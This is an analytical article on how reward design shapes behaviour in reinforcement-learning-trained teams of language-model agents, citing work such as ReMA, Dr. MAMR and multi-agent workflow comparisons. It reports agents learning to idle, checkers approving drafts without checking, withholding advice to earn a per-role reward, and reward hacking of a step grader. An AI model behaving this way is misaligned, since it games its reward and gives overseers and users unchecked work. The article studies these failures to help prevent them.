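# Shared team rewards and per-role rewards in training teams of language models

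## How a team of language models is trained and rewarded

A multi-agent system of language models divides one task among several running instances of a model. Each instance is an agent, and its prompt gives it a role, which may be planning, writing code or checking the result. In most such teams, the agents have not been trained to work together and are coordinated only through prompts and messages. More recently, researchers have begun to train whole teams with reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a task together and receive a score, and an algorithm changes the models' weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed this research and found that nearly all the work it selected fell within the 18 months ending in spring 2026.

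The designer of a team of language models must decide how to assign credit for the team's score. The designer can give every agent the team's outcome as its reward, score each role on its own work, or reward each agent according to an estimate of the difference it made. This choice affects both how quickly the agents learn and what they learn. Some of the behaviour they learn is familiar from human offices, such as idling, approving work without checking it, delegating for no reason, and withholding information. Such behaviour is an organisational failure when it fits an agent's position but not the team's purpose. An incentive conflict is a narrower problem, in which an agent can raise its own reward by an action that lowers the team's result.

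### From a run to an update

A run is one complete attempt by the team at one task, from the prompt to the final result. Take a team of two. A writer drafts a program, a checker either approves the draft or returns it for one more try, and hidden tests decide whether the final program works. The writer's first draft is right 60% of the time. The checker catches 80% of the wrong drafts, the writer then fixes half of the drafts that come back, and nothing the checker does spoils a right draft. The percentages are made up, to keep the arithmetic easy. The team succeeds with probability

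0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.76

If the checker approves everything, the team scores 0.60. Careful checking raises that by 16 percentage points, so the trainer has to teach the checker to do this.

The score at the end of a run can come from a verifier, which checks the output mechanically (here by running the tests and returning 1 or 0), or from a judge, a language model that grades the output. Trainers tend to prefer a verifier where one exists. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used rule-based scores for mathematics and code and avoided learned reward models there, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

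The score then has to reach the weights. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a probability distribution. For any token, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the token becomes more likely in that context. A policy-gradient method multiplies this direction by the score and takes a small step. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, the step is the average over many runs of

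R × ∇ log π(token | context)

where R is the score, π the probability the model gave the token, and ∇ the direction of steepest increase. Nothing in this identifies the tokens that mattered. The method relies on averages: helpful tokens turn up more often in runs that score well.

Averaging out noise in the scores takes many runs, so practical methods reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect anyway. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the direction of the average step, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated. Kapoor (2018) proves this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* from the fact that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, which means that subtracting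 the same amount from every action's score has no effect on average.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by sampling. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a replacement for the baseline in PPO, an older method that trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict scores. GRPO samples a group of runs of the same task and gives run k the advantage

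Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Two mechanisms keep the update small. Clipping limits how much one step can gain from changing an output's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. In the standard version, every token of an output receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step of a proof or to a false start.

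When agents share a team reward, each gets the same credit for a run regardless of what it contributed. Suppose a writer and a checker attempt a task eight times and succeed six times. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a successful run has an advantage of +0.58 and a failed one −1.73. That advantage applies to everything either agent wrote in the run. If the checker approves a draft without reading it and the draft happens to be right, the approval gets +0.58. If the checker finds a real error but the writer fails to fix it, the checker's correct finding gets −1.73. When the agents have shared weights, one model plays both roles, distinguished only by prompt and context, so both updates also change the network that writes the drafts.

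### Three reward designs

Write a₁, …, aₙ for what the n agents do in a run, and R(a₁, …, aₙ) for the team's score.

- A **team reward** gives every agent the same number, rᵢ = R.
- A **per-role reward** applies a separate rule to each role's own output, rᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ, context). The checker might earn one point for each wrong draft it returns.
- A **difference reward** compares the result with what it would have been had agent i done something standard: Dᵢ = R(a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − R(a₁, …, cᵢ, …, aₙ), where cᵢ is a default action and everybody else's action stays the same.

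The natural default for the checker is "approve". Its difference reward is then 1 when the draft was wrong, the checker caught the error and the writer fixed it, and 0 otherwise. Difference rewards are the oldest form of counterfactual credit, which is any reward that subtracts an estimate of what the result would have been if one agent or message had been absent or different.

Systems often mix reward designs. Of the 84 entries in Zhang's survey, 15 use hybrid rewards, ten use a shared reward and three use a role reward. Many of the others are benchmarks or background works with no reward design. Only one method estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. The selection is curated, so these counts are only a rough guide to what researchers have tried.

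The table shows the checker's average reward under each design, for the writer above and for a later one that is right 90% of the time. "Summed variance" is the variance of the reward under careful checking plus the variance under blanket approval. The last column gives the number of runs of each behaviour needed for the gap in average reward to be twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling the gap from luck.

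| Writer right | Checker's reward | Careful | Approves everything | Summed variance | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Team reward | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.422 | 66 |
| 60% | Point per error caught | 0.32 | 0 | 0.218 | 9 |
| 60% | Difference reward | 0.16 | 0 | 0.134 | 21 |
| 90% | Team reward | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.146 | 366 |
| 90% | Point per error caught | 0.08 | 0 | 0.074 | 46 |
| 90% | Difference reward | 0.04 | 0 | 0.038 | 96 |

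### Aligned and informative rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2001) give two tests for such rewards in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. They worked at NASA on large collections of learning programs, such as the routers of a data network, and asked what to reward each program for so that the whole collection does well.

One test of a reward is whether it is aligned, meaning that any change in an agent's own action that raises its reward also raises the team's result. A team reward is aligned because it is the team's result. The difference reward Dᵢ is also aligned. The term it subtracts, R with cᵢ in place of aᵢ, does not contain aᵢ, so a change in aᵢ moves Dᵢ by exactly as much as it moves R. In the table, the gap between careful and careless checking is 0.16 under both rewards. Alignment does not depend on which default action is used.

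The other test is whether the reward is informative, meaning that the effect of an agent's own action can be distinguished from the noise. The team reward does badly on this test, and worse as the team grows, because everyone else's actions also change it. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which tie an employee's interest to the company's but motivate better in a small firm, where people can see their own effect on the share price. In earlier simulations of a crowding problem, in which each player picks a night to visit a bar and both empty and packed nights are bad, they found that a difference reward could outperform the team reward by orders of magnitude.

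In the two-agent team, the noise comes mostly from the writer, because the checker has no control over whether the first draft is right. The team reward includes all of that noise. The difference reward uses the same draft in both terms, so the draft cancels and the summed variance falls to about a third, from 0.422 to 0.134. Suppose the checker happens to read carefully in eight runs of a 16-run GRPO group and approve blindly in the other eight. With the team reward, the blind runs come out ahead in about one such group in six, and the update pushes the checker the wrong way. The two halves tie in another sixth. With the difference reward, blind approval always earns exactly 0, so it can never come out ahead, though about a quarter of the groups contain no successful repair and produce no update. Over enough groups both rewards push the checker in the right direction, but the difference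 reward needs fewer runs.

The reward of one point per error caught is the most informative of the three because it needs only nine runs. Its weakness is alignment, although this does not show up in the simple example. There, the checker sees only finished drafts and cannot spoil them, so it can raise its count only by catching more errors, which helps the team. If either condition fails, the checker can raise its count without helping the team.

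A checker that returns every draft catches every error, which raises its reward from 0.32 to 0.40 per run, but it also returns correct drafts as false alarms. If the writer breaks a returned correct draft with probability q, the team's success rate is 0.80 − 0.60q. This is lower than the careful checker's 0.76 when q exceeds about 7%, and lower than the rate with no checking when q exceeds one third.

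If a checker advises the writer before the writer starts, and the advice raises the writer's success rate from 60% to 90%, the team's score rises from 0.76 to 0.94. But the checker then catches only 0.08 errors per run instead of 0.32, so if it is rewarded for catching errors, it gets more reward by withholding the advice. Training reinforces whatever the reward favors, so the checker can learn to withhold advice without anyone designing it to.

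The difference reward also shrinks as the writer improves, from 0.16 to 0.04, so a shrinking reward alone is no sign of conflict. Conflict can arise when the agent's own actions change the subtracted term, and whether they do depends on where the comparison starts. If the default is a checker that gives no advice and then approves, the baseline is 0.60 whether or not the actual checker advises, and advising earns 0.34 against 0.16 for silence. But if the trainer freezes the finished draft and measures only what approving it would have changed, the baseline already contains the effect of the advice. Advising then earns 0.04 and silence 0.16, so the conflict returns even though the reward is called "counterfactual". The one-line proof assumes that the replaced action is everything agent i did that could have changed the outcome. Some methods remove an agent from the whole run and others rerun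 the team from a single message, so they differ in how much of the agent's behavior they replace.

Difference rewards have a practical cost as well. In the example the counterfactual is cheap: run the tests on the original draft. In general, as Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out, each agent's reward needs a separate simulation of what would have happened, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, is the deep-learning form of the idea. A central network, the critic, learns to predict the team's return Q from the situation s and everyone's actions. For agent i the advantage is

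Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of aᵢ)

with the sum over all the actions a′ open to the agent. The baseline is therefore the agent's own average behaviour, and no default is necessary. Suppose a critic can tell wrong drafts from right ones. On a wrong draft, returning it is worth 0.5 and approving it 0. A checker that returns 80% of wrong drafts has a baseline of 0.4, so returning gets +0.1 and approving −0.4. On a right draft both actions are worth 1, and the advantage is zero whichever the checker takes. An average over the agent's options does not depend on the option it took, so the baseline adds no bias, for the same reason as in ordinary policy gradients.

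All of this depends on the critic. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a short list of possible actions and the critic could output a value for each one. An agent that writes paragraphs has no such list, and a critic that misjudges drafts would give agents the wrong credit.

### Two causes of idling

An idle agent contributes little while its teammates do the task. The best-known explanation comes from economics, but it fits trained language models less well than it seems to.

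*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) models a team whose members produce something together, each at some cost in effort, and shows that free riding follows when they divide the output among themselves. Its opening theorem, as stated by Rasmusen (1987), is that no contract that pays out exactly what the team produces can induce everyone to work efficiently. Effort is worth making as long as it adds more to the output than it costs, but each member weighs the full cost of their effort against only a share of the gain. Because the shares must add up to the whole output, the members cannot each receive the full gain. Suppose a careful check adds 0.16 to the team's result and costs the checker 0.10 in the same units. A checker that gets half of the result receives only 0.08 for the check, which is less than its cost, so it does not check.

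Neither assumption has to hold in training. The trainer can give every agent the full team reward, so the reward does not have to be divided. Holmstrom's own solution is a principal, an outside party who runs a scheme that need not balance the budget, and a trainer is already in that position. And writing tokens does not lower a language model's reward unless the reward includes a penalty for them. If each agent's reward is the full team reward with no other term, no agent has an incentive to free-ride.

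A penalty on length or delay again gives the checker a reason to avoid effort. Suppose its reward drops by 0.05 whenever it reads a draft carefully. If the writer is right 60% of the time, checking adds 0.16 to the reward, which is more than the penalty. If the writer is right 90% of the time, checking adds only 0.04, so the checker earns more by approving everything, and the team's score falls from 0.94 to 0.90. A penalty that did no harm early in training can therefore stop the checker from checking once the writer improves. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the time saved was really worth 0.05 to the designer.

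A weak reward signal can also lead the checker to idle, even when incentives don't conflict. Under the plain team reward, careful checking always earns a higher expected reward than idling, but the difference gets harder to detect as the writer improves. Detecting it takes about 66 runs of each behaviour with the 60% writer and 366 with the 90% writer. Until then, anything else that favours short approvals, including chance, can make idling a habit. Exploration makes the problem worse. Kapoor describes how one agent's early success can discourage another from exploring, because the second agent's experiments mostly disrupt what already works. If a beginner checker returns drafts at random and causes more than a third of the correct ones to break, it lowers the team's result, and even a perfect difference reward would teach it to stop returning drafts.

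A checker may go idle because its reward signal is weak or because its length penalty is too high, and the two causes need different fixes. More precise credit assignment fixes a weak signal. Under an excessive length penalty, it would only make the checker learn to idle faster, so the penalty has to be removed. Idleness alone does not show which cause is responsible, and this also applies to ReMA, a planner-and-reasoner team whose reasoner goes idle.

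### Many copies and one question

The same issue arises in proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for one person to check. In HCH (a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH"), which Paul Christiano proposed, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies can consult further copies. In iterated amplification, a related training scheme, a person works with many copies of a model to produce better answers than the model does alone. The next model learns to reproduce those answers, and the cycle repeats.

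These proposals depend on the copies cooperating to answer the top-level question, even though each sees only its own piece. This can fail through what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "lost purposes", where a subtask continues after it has stopped serving the goal that gave rise to it. For example, a copy that must find errors in a proof may keep finding trivial ones after the proof has become irrelevant to the question. In the ideal version of HCH, the copies are thoughtful people who might notice this, but trained models have whatever habits their rewards gave them. Scoring each subanswer is a form of per-role reward, so it has the same problem as the checker's reward. Scoring only the top answer rewards every copy for the shared goal, but gives a very weak signal to a copy five levels down. Experiments with small trained teams can show which habits each kind of reward produces when the copies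 are language models, but they cannot settle whether such schemes would work at scale.

### Failures without joint training

Some organisational failures in a trained team have causes other than its reward. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 annotated records of teams at work in seven popular frameworks. They read 150 of these closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. They also note that using a team often brings minimal gains on common benchmarks.

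In a more recent experiment, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents directly with teams. They gave each task either to one coding agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and had a low average cost, but no program could do both, so the builders had to choose. With three of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agent's: 59 percentage points fewer with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest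 gap of the five models, 3 points, so the gap does not simply grow with ability.

The proposed mechanism is diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, agents in teams less often tested the assembled program, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often tried to repair it when they did. Once a regression accounts for those three behaviours, the single agent's lead over the team, pooled across models, shrinks from 0.24 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence, but the model that labelled the transcripts received each run's final result beforehand, which may have biased its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The link was also weaker in the recommender task. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were prompted to consider safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who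 was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it.

The agents in that experiment received no rewards. The developer had already trained the models individually, and good instruction-following often means staying within an assigned module. So a checker that approves drafts without proper checking after joint training may have learned the habit from its reward, or may have had it before joint training began. To tell which, one has to compare the trained team with the same team before joint training, or train two copies from the same starting point under different rewards.

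## One outcome for a planner and a reasoner: how one agent goes idle

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents that solve mathematics problems in conversation. The design is meant to separate deciding what to try from working it out, where a single model does both in one stream of text. The planner, which the paper calls the meta-thinking agent, writes an instruction. The reasoner carries it out and replies, and the planner reads the reply, then writes the next instruction. The planner ends the run by writing a finish tag, and the reasoner then states the final answer. The two agents share weights.

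Each run earns a single reward of 1 if the final answer is right and the planner wrote the tag, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, with 16 runs per problem, then gives every turn in a run the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it, so this is almost a pure team reward.

Wan and colleagues also built a simpler version with one plan, one solution and separate weights. In that version, the planner's reward was the average correctness of the reasoner's answers, minus one point if the planner wrote out an answer itself. They list no such penalty for the conversational version, so nothing in the planner's reward there keeps it from doing the whole calculation.

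Training the conversational version raised accuracy from about 55% to 70% on the training problems and by about 5% on average across seven test sets. But under some limits on the number and length of turns, the model either repeated itself endlessly or began to return empty replies after a few turns.

### Blank replies and how to measure influence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, looked more closely at those empty replies. In teams trained with ReMA, the reasoner often returned a blank in the middle of a run, or just summarised or copied what the planner had written. In one of their examples, the team must count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner does the entire calculation in its first turn, but overlooks that E appears twice and gets 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner could have caught the mistake by counting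 the letters, but it returns a blank. The planner then writes the finish tag, and the reasoner copies out 2,520.

To measure idling across many runs, they adapted a technique from interpretability research. They blocked the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text, to every token of one step, and compared its predictions for the next step with and without the block. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A small divergence meant that the blocked step had little influence on the next one.

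This score detects idling better than it measures usefulness. A blank step has no text to block, so it scores near zero by construction, and a copied step scores low because the original is still visible. But a high score doesn't show that a step was useful, because a wrong step can also change the next message a great deal.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 steps, the team's reward dropped to zero. The reasoner may have started leaving even its final turn blank, where it has to state the answer, but the paper does not report whether it did. Idling in earlier turns alone cannot explain the drop, since a planner working alone should still solve many problems.

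### The MATH500 scores

The paper pairs the influence measurements with accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems. Dr. MAMR is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Team | MATH500 | Reasoner's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 | Far below the planner's |
| ReMA training, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but below the untrained level |
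| Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | Rises during training |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500, which is less than the standard error of about 1.9 points for a score near 75%. Averaged over seven test sets, the team's score rose from 50.2 before training to 52.0 after ReMA training. A single agent trained with GRPO reached 55.1, and Dr. MAMR reached 58.4. So ReMA training helped the team a little, but less than the same kind of training helped a single agent.

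The scores in the first two rows also appear in Wan and colleagues' results, where 75.0 belongs to a single model prompted to reason step by step and 74.4 to the simpler ReMA, with one plan and one solution. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, all seven untrained scores and four of the seven ReMA scores match the earlier paper to the second decimal. The ReMA matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the scores were carried over from the earlier paper, the drop occurred in runs with a single exchange, which have no intermediate replies to leave blank. The two scores would then not be evidence of how much idling hurts performance, though the influence measurements would still hold.

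The new prompt in the third row forbade the reasoner from returning an empty reply and the planner from calculating the final answer. The narrower gap in influence may be due as much to the second instruction as to the first.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idling to the loss formula, the expression that turns advantages into weight updates. ReMA's version of GRPO averages over the turns of each run, to stop long runs from dominating the update. Leaving clipping aside, one turn contributes

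(1/T) × A × g

where T is the number of turns in the run, A is the advantage, and g is the direction that makes the turn's text more likely. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run earn the same reward, each turn of the first has a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the second 1/4. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem: the turn in the shorter run gets the larger update unless its counterpart in the longer run has a g that is larger by at least the ratio of the turn counts, here a factor of two.

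Over the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than other runs. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, since a longer run has more opportunities to contain a blank reply. The proposed explanation for idling is that training reinforces successful short runs more strongly, along with the blank replies in them.

When runs fail, the shorter one is punished more. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the two-turn run gets a push of −1/2, and each turn of the four-turn run gets −1/4. Zhang and colleagues write that in this case "the shorter one is penalized less", but this contradicts their own theorem, because a larger update with a negative advantage is a larger penalty. In earlier work, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues studied a closely related division in standard GRPO, which divides each answer's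 contribution by its number of tokens. They found that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes from this that training on failures alone encourages longer outputs.

The successes and failures can cancel exactly, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. Take the earlier group of eight runs with six successes, where a success has an advantage of +0.58 and a failure has −1.73. Suppose the reasoner's first reply is blank in four runs of two turns each and substantive in the other four runs, which have four turns each. Each set of four runs has three successes and one failure.

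- Blank replies: (3 × 0.58 − 1.73) / 2 = 0
- Substantive replies: (3 × 0.58 − 1.73) / 4 = 0

Neither kind of reply gains. Now suppose the blank half has two successes and two failures, and the substantive half always succeeds. The blank replies get a total push of −1.15 and the substantive ones +0.58. Dividing by two instead of four makes the push against blank replies stronger.

So averaging over turns does not favour short runs in general, but it can favour blank replies if the number of turns depends on the outcome. Suppose that after a blank reply, successful runs end in two turns but failed ones take four, because the planner keeps trying. With three successes and one failure, the blank replies get 3 × 0.58/2 − 1.73/4 = +0.43, although they succeed no more often than the group as a whole. If substantive replies follow the same pattern at twice the length, they get only +0.22, and blank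 replies become more likely relative to substantive ones. It is unclear whether ReMA's runs follow this pattern, because the paper gives average turn counts only for runs with and without idling, not for successes and failures separately. The ELLIPSE run is a short failure, the kind the formula penalises most.

Chance could also contribute. Turns in short runs get larger updates in both directions, so a few lucky runs can move the model a long way towards blank replies. Once nearly every reply is blank, few runs show what a real reply would achieve.

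None of this explains which agent goes idle, because the division treats both agents' turns alike. A more likely reason is that the planner sees the problem first, can solve it, and is the only one that decides when the run ends.

### Three repairs

Dr. MAMR makes three changes to ReMA. The first removes the division by the number of turns, so that a turn has the same weight in a short run as in a long one.

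The second is a reward for influence. For every step, the trainer hides that step from the history and computes how much the probability of the next message changes. One message in one run gives a noisy estimate, and generating several continuations of every step would take too much computation. The trainer therefore compares embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) to group steps from different runs that express nearly the same idea, and gives each step its group's average influence. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", after a formula from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all the teams it could belong to. Their printed formula gives influential steps a negative score, which is presumably a misprint, since influence rose in training.

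The third change lets the reasoner start again. In longer conversations, the reasoner may keep relying on its own early mistakes, so it can write a restart marker, discard its earlier replies and work afresh from the planner's instructions. To score a restart, the trainer hides the reasoner's replies from before it and measures how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart earns +1 if hiding them makes a right answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. Because the base model rarely restarts on its own, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

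The advantage is a weighted sum in which influence and restarts each have a weight of 0.1 and the team's outcome has a weight of 1. The ablation removes one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter team. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
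| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |

Every change seems to help, and the influence reward helps most. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 20.0 and 13.3 is two problems, but the versions rank in nearly the same order on all four tests. The ablation reports only accuracy, not how often the reasoner in each version returned a blank, so we can't tell from it which change stopped the idling. It also doesn't include a version of ReMA with only the division removed.

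Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, scoring every turn with a model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Another possible cause is their printed formula, which adds the score to the probability ratio. This ratio compares a turn's probability under the current weights with its probability when the model wrote it, and clipping keeps it close to 1. The score does not depend on the weights, so adding it cannot make well-graded turns more likely. But it can push the ratio over the clipping limit, and then turns from successful runs get no update while turns from failed runs are still penalized. If the code matched the formula, the team learned mostly from its failures, and the experiment provides little evidence about step-by-step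 scoring.

### Being heeded and being right

The influence reward resembles counterfactual credit because it is based on what would have happened without a step. But it compares only the probabilities of the next message and doesn't take the team's result into account. In the ELLIPSE run, the planner's faulty calculation is probably the most influential step, because without it the reasoner would have had nothing to copy.

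At a weight of 0.1, this rarely matters in a group with both successes and failures. If a failed run has an outcome advantage of −1.73, a step whose influence is two standard deviations above average gains only 0.2, so its total stays far below zero. But when every run in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero for all of them, and only the influence and restart rewards remain. On problems too hard for the team, training would then reinforce whichever steps the other agent followed, right or wrong, unless the trainer filters out such groups. This is an inference from the formula, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the steps that earned the most for influence were more often correct. They found that accuracy rose, so any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

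The closest evidence comes from a side experiment by Wan and colleagues. They rewarded the planner for consistency, the share of the reasoner's sampled answers that matched the most common one, whether or not that answer was correct. The planner wrote more detailed steps and tended to include the final answer, despite a penalty for doing so. The reasoner began to check the planner's solution instead of carrying out a plan, and a stock phrase for introducing such a check became 30 times as frequent. The reward thus changed which agent solved the problem, which Wan and colleagues describe as a role reversal. They report no accuracy for this reward in their analysis, so it is unclear whether the team was worse off.

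### Team reward or loss formula

Zhang's survey classifies idle agents as a problem of shared rewards because an agent can contribute almost nothing and still receive equal credit. That is true of ReMA, but an agent that can idle without losing its share of the credit still gains nothing by idling. The reasoner is rewarded for the team's result, so it can't benefit from a blank reply that makes the team miss an answer, and there is no incentive conflict. The team reward does not, however, give a clear signal that a real reply was worth more than a blank one. The planner and reasoner are the same model, so once the planner has worked out the answer, the reasoner can add little beyond a second check, which helps only when the planner is wrong and the reasoner notices.

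Idling also occurs without averaging over turns. In another of Wan and colleagues' experiments, each run had a single exchange, in which a planner with separate weights chose between breaking the problem down, rewriting it and passing it on with no advice. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon settled on giving no advice. Wan and colleagues explain this as a way to avoid the penalties for badly formatted output that it risked by trying to help. An 8-billion-parameter planner kept using the other options on harder problems.

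The best evidence that the loss formula causes idling is that Dr. MAMR loses five points of accuracy when the division is put back. But the difference may not come from idling, because dropping the division also lets the model learn more from long runs, whichever agent does the work in them. On balance, the division explains less of ReMA's idling than a team reward that doesn't split credit between the agents and a planner that is free to do everything. The division may have sped up the idling if failed runs were long. Training ReMA with only the division removed and counting the blank replies would show how much the division contributed.

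## One outcome in three workflows: a comparison with single-agent training

ReMA's team improved with training but still did worse than a single trained agent. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a larger scale. They trained three kinds of team under a team reward and compared each with a single agent trained on the same problems.

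- A generator writes a solution, and an evaluator accepts it or returns it with comments. The generator gets at most three attempts in mathematics and two in programming.
- Three voters solve the problem independently, and an aggregator reads their solutions and gives the final answer.
- An orchestrator assigns work to up to three workers, and a synthesizer turns what they write into the final answer.

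They trained each team on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) and either shared or separate weights. They ran each of the 36 resulting settings once. With separate weights, each type of role has its own adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The three voters have the same type of role, so they still share one adapter. Every output in a run gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

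### Teams against one agent

The table gives accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 training steps.

| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one answer | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Generator and evaluator, separate weights | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Generator and evaluator, shared weights | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
| Same workflow, single-agent model in both roles | 32.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 |
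| Voters and aggregator, separate weights | 28.5 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
| Voters and aggregator, shared weights | 28.3 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
| Same workflow, single-agent model in every role | 32.1 | 50.2 | 71.0 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer, separate weights | 36.0 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer, shared weights | 31.6 | 52.3 | 69.6 |
| Same workflow, single-agent model in every role | 37.7 | 58.5 | 76.1 |
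| Majority vote over three single-agent answers | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| Single agent, one answer with twice the length limit | 33.8 | 57.4 | 74.6 |

Training helped every team. At 1.7B parameters, the untrained workflows solved between 28% and 34% of the problems, and the trained ones solved between 46% and 58%. The generator and evaluator with separate weights did best at that size, solving 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for the single agent.

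But comparing a team that writes several answers with a single agent that writes one is a weak test. The stricter control uses the model from single-agent training in every role of the workflow, including roles it was not trained for. Across both subjects, the control was significantly better than the team in 17 of the 24 settings with voters or workers, and the other seven showed no clear difference. Only generator-evaluator teams beat the control, in six of their twelve settings, five of them with separate weights. They also lost to it in four, most heavily in programming at 4B, where the team with separate weights solved 30.3% of the problems and the control solved 39.3%.

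Two alternatives that use less compute score close to even the winning team. At 1.7B, a majority vote over three answers from the single agent scores 57.8%. One longer answer scores 57.4% and uses about 4,000 tokens per problem, compared with the team's 7,500. These gaps are too small to rank the three, since each model comes from one training run and its best checkpoint was chosen on the same problems used to score it. The single agent was also still improving at step 300 and reached 53.9% by step 390.

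Teams whose weights are not trained face the same problem. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen*, optimised only the prompts and gave each search the same number of model calls. A team of planner, executor and critic completed 76.9% of simulated household tasks, compared with 75.4% for one agent, a difference well within chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task.

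### What the evaluator checks

The winning team's evaluator checks much less than its name suggests. The table shows how often evaluators returned a first attempt, split by whether the attempt finished before the length limit and whether its answer was right. The rows for trained models use the last checkpoint that Zeng and colleagues sampled.

| Evaluator | Unfinished and wrong | Finished and wrong | Finished and right |
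|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0 of 49 | 22 of 987 | 0 of 376 |
| 1.7B, separate weights | 683 of 756 | 2 of 99 | 0 of 550 |
| 4B, untrained | 52 of 52 | 464 of 692 | 137 of 668 |
| 4B, separate weights | all | 1 of 11 | 5 of 548 |
| 4B, shared weights | 370 of 373 | 115 of 200 | 474 of 836 |

At step 370 of the 1.7B run with separate weights, after the team's accuracy had fallen to about 54%, the evaluator returned 90% of the unfinished wrong attempts but only two of the 99 finished wrong ones. It had learned to check whether a solution was complete, and it accepted nearly every one that was. Earlier in training it had returned more of the finished wrong attempts, 29% at step 160 and about 15% at step 260, the best checkpoint.

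The 4B evaluator with shared weights is only an apparent exception, because it returned finished attempts at almost the same rate whether they were wrong (115 of 200, or 58%) or right (57%). The untrained 4B model could tell them apart to some extent, returning 67% of the wrong attempts and 21% of the right ones. The gap may have narrowed partly because the wrong answers that remain after training are probably harder to spot.

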